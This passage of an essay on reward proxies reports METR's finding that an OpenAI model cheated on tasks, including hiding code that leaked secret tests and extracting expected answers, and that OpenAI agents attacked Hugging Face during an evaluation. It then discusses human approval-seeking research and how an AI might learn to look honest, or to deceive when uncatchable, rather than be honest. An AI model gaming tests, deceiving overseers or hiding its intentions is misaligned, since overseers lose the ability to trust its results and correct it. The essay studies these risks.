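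The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats the attempts in which it cheated.

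| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

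These results do not show why the model cheated. Training that rewarded passing tests is a plausible cause, since experiments have produced similar behaviour, but METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The cause is also unclear for a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored.

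METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected incidents is itself a proxy for actual misbehaviour. If developers keep changing a model until they detect nothing, they may select for honesty, concealment or some of each. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would increase the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

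Telling honesty from concealment requires access to a company's internal systems, and companies decide who gets it. OpenAI gave METR unusual access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning, but had the right to review and approve what METR published. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

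## People who learn from the approval of others

Children learn partly from how others react to them, such as when parents praise or scold them or friends laugh at their jokes. Most people who grow up this way sometimes flatter each other, but many will also tell a friend an unwelcome truth or return a lost wallet when nobody is looking. People are therefore mixed evidence on whether an objective drawn from approval can remain a good proxy.

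### Likes, shares and moral outrage

Social media platforms count likes and shares, so researchers can study how approval changes behaviour. In 2021, the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues published an analysis of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They used a program to recognise tweets that expressed moral outrage. Users who received more likes and shares for outrage later expressed more of it, as one would expect if the feedback worked like a reward in reinforcement learning. The effect from one day to the next was small.

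These data alone cannot show that the likes caused the outrage, since a long-running scandal could increase both. Brady and his colleagues therefore also ran two experiments with a total of 240 people, who chose what to post on a simulated social network. The researchers controlled the feedback, and participants again expressed more outrage when it was rewarded. The experiments are better evidence of a cause, but people posting on a mock network don't risk losing friends or jobs.

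Users also matched the level of outrage that was normal in their own network. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less effect on what people posted. Users there could already see what their network expected, so they had less need of feedback to learn it.

The study measured what people wrote, not what they felt, so some users may have been performing for their followers. More outrage isn't always worse, because some of it is deserved. But a like shows only that a reader enjoyed or agreed with an accusation. If unfair accusations earn as many likes as fair ones, users learn to accuse people without learning to check whether the accusations are fair.

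### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, in what people want. In what he calls "value capture", someone with rich or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to pursue that instead. For example, a woman buys a step counter to become healthier, and ends up pursuing steps even when her knees hurt. A scholar who wanted to understand something may come to want citations. The hospital managers who met their waiting-time targets by relabelling trolleys presumably still knew what the targets were for, but in a complete case of value capture people lose sight of the original purpose.

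Nguyen argues that metrics are a poor substitute for personal values because they have to mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. To achieve this, their designers remove whatever depends on context or takes experience to judge. Personal values should fit a person's character and circumstances, and people normally adjust them when living by them goes badly. Someone who adopts a platform's count of likes as a goal can't adjust it, because the platform decides what to count.

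The best objection is that people have always taken their values from others, and that simple measures often help them. A runner may care only about her race time for a season, and be fitter and happier as a result. If she endorses the new goal on reflection, it is not obvious why her old values are the right standard. The same difficulty arises for the eight standards for changing preferences.

A defender of Nguyen can reply that the runner has not been captured as long as she would drop the goal if it stopped being good for her. That seems right, but it makes value capture hard to identify from outside, because a captured runner and an enthusiastic one do the same training. Nguyen also argues from examples, which show that approval and other metrics can replace a person's values but not how often this happens.

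### A reward for the thought of approval

People often behave well when no one is watching, though they would have no reason to if approval worked only through likes and praise. In *Social drives 2*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes an explanation. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad, and makes food good when we are hungry. One part of this function, which he calls Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire feels good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us.

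Byrnes attributes the reward to a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that responds to another person's apparent feelings. The response depends on whether we regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much physiological arousal the encounter causes, which tracks how important the person seems. This would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

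Most importantly, the circuit also responds to imagined approval. Someone who wears baggy jeans because his friends like them gets a little pleasure from picturing their reaction, even when he is alone. This pleasure is much weaker than that of real praise, but it is immediate and always available. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may imagine approval like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone he respects compliments one of his own essays, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

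He believes that this habit shapes how people see themselves. Thinking about oneself usually involves some idea of how one looks to others, so imagining oneself doing something feels good when others admire it. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will regard the walks as what he really wants and the reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. He will also use willpower to support whichever desire he identifies with.

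People can therefore take pride in standing up for a principle even when everyone around them will think less of them for it. On Byrnes's account, they are responding to the imagined approval of people they admire, who may be absent, dead or fictional. A commenter on Byrnes's December 2025 follow-up essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, compared this to Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise, not merely receive it.

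### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

The follow-up essay distinguishes rewards that depend on outward behaviour from rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a “desire to be noticed following the rules”, rather than pride in following them. The robot isn't penalised for breaking the rules unnoticed, and it gets the same reward for tricking the engineer into thinking it followed them as for actually following them.

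Approval Reward is different because it can respond to a plan before anyone acts on it. The inputs to a man's reward function include his thoughts, which his friends can't see. If he considers tricking a friend into admiring him, he may picture what the friend would think of the trick, and the plan becomes less attractive. A reward based only on the friend's visible reaction would favour the trick if it worked.

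Byrnes made a related point in 2026. Someone who cares how a cartoon character would judge him has no reason to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. This kind of pride isn't a desire for a future in which people approve, so it gives no reason to change them. Byrnes contrasts it with a desire for status, which would give a sufficiently powerful AI system a reason to turn people into adoring fans.

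To illustrate how much protection an inner reward gives, suppose that being caught in a lie brings 100 points of disapproval and that the mere thought of lying adds 12 points of discomfort.

| Situation | Value of lying, outward reward only | Value of lying, with inner discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lie gains 10, 20% chance of being caught | −10 | −22 |
| Lie gains 10, 5% chance of being caught | +5 | −7 |
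| Lie gains 10, no chance of being caught | +10 | −2 |
| Lie gains 30, no chance of being caught | +30 | +18 |

With only the outward reward, a person starts to lie once the chance of being caught falls below 10%. The discomfort of lying prevents the small lie even when detection is impossible, but not the lie that gains 30. An inner reward can make honesty depend less on surveillance, but only if it is strong enough to outweigh the temptation.

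Discomfort about secret wrongdoing may also wear off. Byrnes thinks people feel it partly because the situation resembles occasions when they were caught. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't remove the feeling at once, just as knowing that a spider is in a sealed box doesn't remove the fear of it. But he is confident of this only in the short term. If each undetected lie weakened the discomfort in the example by 5%, four lies told for larger gains would reduce it to 9.8 points, and the small lie would then be worth telling too.

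### How people avoid disapproval without behaving better

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward drives bad behaviour as well as good. It leads people to compete for credit, feign ignorance of problems, sugar-coat bad news and flatter. He also lists reasons someone's disapproval might not hurt us. We may not be paying attention to the person, or may pay attention without reacting to them as a person. We may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that they approve. Since disapproval is unpleasant, people have a motive to bring these conditions about.

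Someone whose friends dislike his conduct can find new friends. This corrupts the feedback by changing the judges, without deceiving anyone. Choosing the most approving of ten possible friends is best-of-n sampling applied to judges. Byrnes thinks powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers because they have the most candidates to choose from and because subordinates care especially strongly about important people's approval. He considers himself unusually frank, but has noticed this desire for approval when talking to famous people he admires.

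People can also replace the judges they imagine. One commenter reported deliberately swapping the imagined person whose approval mattered to them for a fictional character of their choosing. They had been selfless to an unhealthy degree, and afterwards felt pride in acting for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before. They also stopped grieving in the usual way, and called the result a mess. This is a single unverified anecdote, but it is a direct report of someone tampering with the inner judge that was supposed to be hard to manipulate.

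The mechanism also does not favour good norms over bad ones. It can reward honesty or ruthlessness, depending on whom a person admires. Another commenter gave the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. A doctor who cared mainly about what his colleagues would think had a reason not to take the idea seriously, however many patients it might save. Byrnes himself points out that most people in history accepted slavery and massacres, even though they knew that the victims had feelings.

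This limits what we can learn about robustness from pride. A man who has internalised his group's standards is hard to sway with a few likes, whether the standards are good or bad. The Twitter users in extreme networks may be an example, since their outrage depended less on feedback than other people's did. Someone who has internalised the judges' approval can stay unaffected if the judges are later manipulated, but he also keeps any errors they had already passed on.

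### Restraint and equality of power

People mostly learn to behave well among others who can penalise them for behaving badly. A child who cheats at games loses playmates, and an adult who cheats business partners may lose his livelihood. In 2026, Byrnes considered whether human decency depends on such penalties, and presented the question as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist.

Byrnes's pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something false, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A system far more capable than the people around it could devise lies that it had no plausible chance of being caught in, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, the desire for approval leads people of comparable power to cooperate, but it offers little protection against someone with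 power over everyone else.

The optimist replies that fear of being caught does not fit the details of Byrnes's behaviour. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly worries about disagreeing with people in public, which he knows will annoy them. He seems to care about being an honest and accurate person. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

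Neither example is strong evidence. Introspection is an unreliable way to learn what a motive depends on, and one favourable case selected from the world's long-serving leaders proves little. Lee also lacked absolute power, as the optimist concedes. Byrnes concluded that some motives do survive extreme inequality of power, but that they develop only under certain conditions.

Institutions provide some evidence on a larger scale. Byrnes argues that checks and balances alone can't keep a society honest, because the people who operate them could collude. He thinks they work because most people, roughly 99% by his estimate, take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them, so honest officials can find and remove the few who don't. If he is right, approval can support a stable system despite its faults. But this stability depends on many people of similar power watching each other,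 so it does not show that any one of them would behave well without the rest.

### Whether the drive exists

Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has located the circuit. Byrnes supposes that it involves some of the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that no one has studied yet. The behaviour he wants to explain is better established. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed set of psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish others for breaking them. People could have such a capacity even if no single reward for approval produces it.

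Researchers also dispute how much of the capacity is inborn. According to Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the prevailing theory is that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules. She argues that the evidence better supports her cultural-evolutionary alternative, which defines norms through the behaviour of complying with, enforcing and commenting on them.

One of Byrnes's commenters suggested that a rational agent facing an uncertain future might learn to seek approval without any special drive, because a good reputation is nearly always useful. Byrnes replied that clever agents drop rules of thumb that stop being useful. He learned as a child to wear boots in the snow, but now that he understands the reason, he sometimes goes without. A learned habit of seeking approval should disappear wherever it wasn't useful. He thinks the drive is innate because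 it appears early and reliably, and because people can't stop caring about admiration even when it will have no further consequences.

Other commenters doubted that the concept is precise enough to test. Byrnes says that someone who saves for a car is usually rewarded immediately by pride in the plan. One reader objected that a concept this broad could cover almost anything, and asked what it predicts that rival explanations don't. Another reader described wanting very much to be liked but feeling almost no guilt, which looks like a counterexample. Byrnes suggested that the guilt might be there unnoticed, but stressed that he was speculating. He may be right, but a theory that can explain both guilt and its apparent absence needs an independent measure of guilt.

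A third reader asked how people came to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so the wish for approval could maintain the practice but not start it. Byrnes agreed that something else must have started it, and suggested that people first got angry at those who directly made their lives worse. Onlookers learned to infer what people valued from their anger, and people could then win approval by getting angry at those who broke a norm.

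### What a comparable AI system would need

One commenter described RLHF as essentially pure training in Approval Reward, and Byrnes broadly agreed. By his own distinction, though, the two differ importantly, because a reward model scores the answer a system gives, which is outward behaviour. The score can't reflect whether the system was trying to inform the user or only to sound informative, unless the answer shows it.

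Byrnes illustrated the consequence in 2026 with an overseer called Hugh. A system may not be honest every time Hugh approves of it, but Hugh expresses approval every time. A system that learns what its rewarded actions have in common is therefore more likely to learn to impress Hugh than to be honest. Byrnes added that appearing honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because the impression someone makes helps predict the other person's immediate reaction.

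Byrnes prefers a less direct route. A man may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. An AI system might follow the second path, starting with an innate dislike of being confused and coming to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Its honesty would then not have started as a way to please people. Byrnes calls this route convoluted and admits that he may favour it because it resembles his own temperament.

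To build anything like Approval Reward, developers would need at least three things that rating-based training does not supply. The system would need internal concepts of human feelings that its reward function could recognise. It would have to apply those concepts when it met or thought about people, and those thoughts would have to trigger the reward. Developers would also have to decide whose approval counts. A commenter pointed out that people can tell what birds like and dislike without caring about the birds' approval, and a very capable system might regard people in the same way.

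The part that reads the system's thoughts would itself be a proxy, and optimisation could exploit its errors as it could those of a sycophancy detector. If this part keeps learning from actual praise and blame, it may learn that undetected deception goes unpunished, but if it stops learning, it may misjudge situations that nobody foresaw. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but notes that people face the same dilemma.

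He does not claim to have a solution. He told one commenter that he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an advanced AI system, but no proof that it can't. He also expects such systems to lack it unless programmers deliberately put it in. He makes an exception for language models, which show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, but takes no position on whether that behaviour would last as the models become more capable.

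An experiment could compare two versions of one model that learn from the same overseers. The first would be rewarded only for what the overseers see, and the second also for what its internal states indicate about its intentions. Both versions would then get repeated chances to mislead the overseers without being caught. Byrnes's account would gain support if the second version still refused to mislead them after hundreds of chances, and also refused to choose more lenient overseers. The account would lose support if the second version's behaviour got worse while its internal states still seemed to indicate good intentions, or if the first version proved just as trustworthy.

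Researchers could run a similar test on people by giving them many small chances to cheat in ways they know nobody can trace. If cheating stayed rare as the chances accumulated, that would suggest pride can sustain itself for some time without a real judge. If cheating rose steadily, that would suggest human honesty needs at least an occasional risk of being found out, and a system that no one could catch would lack that support.
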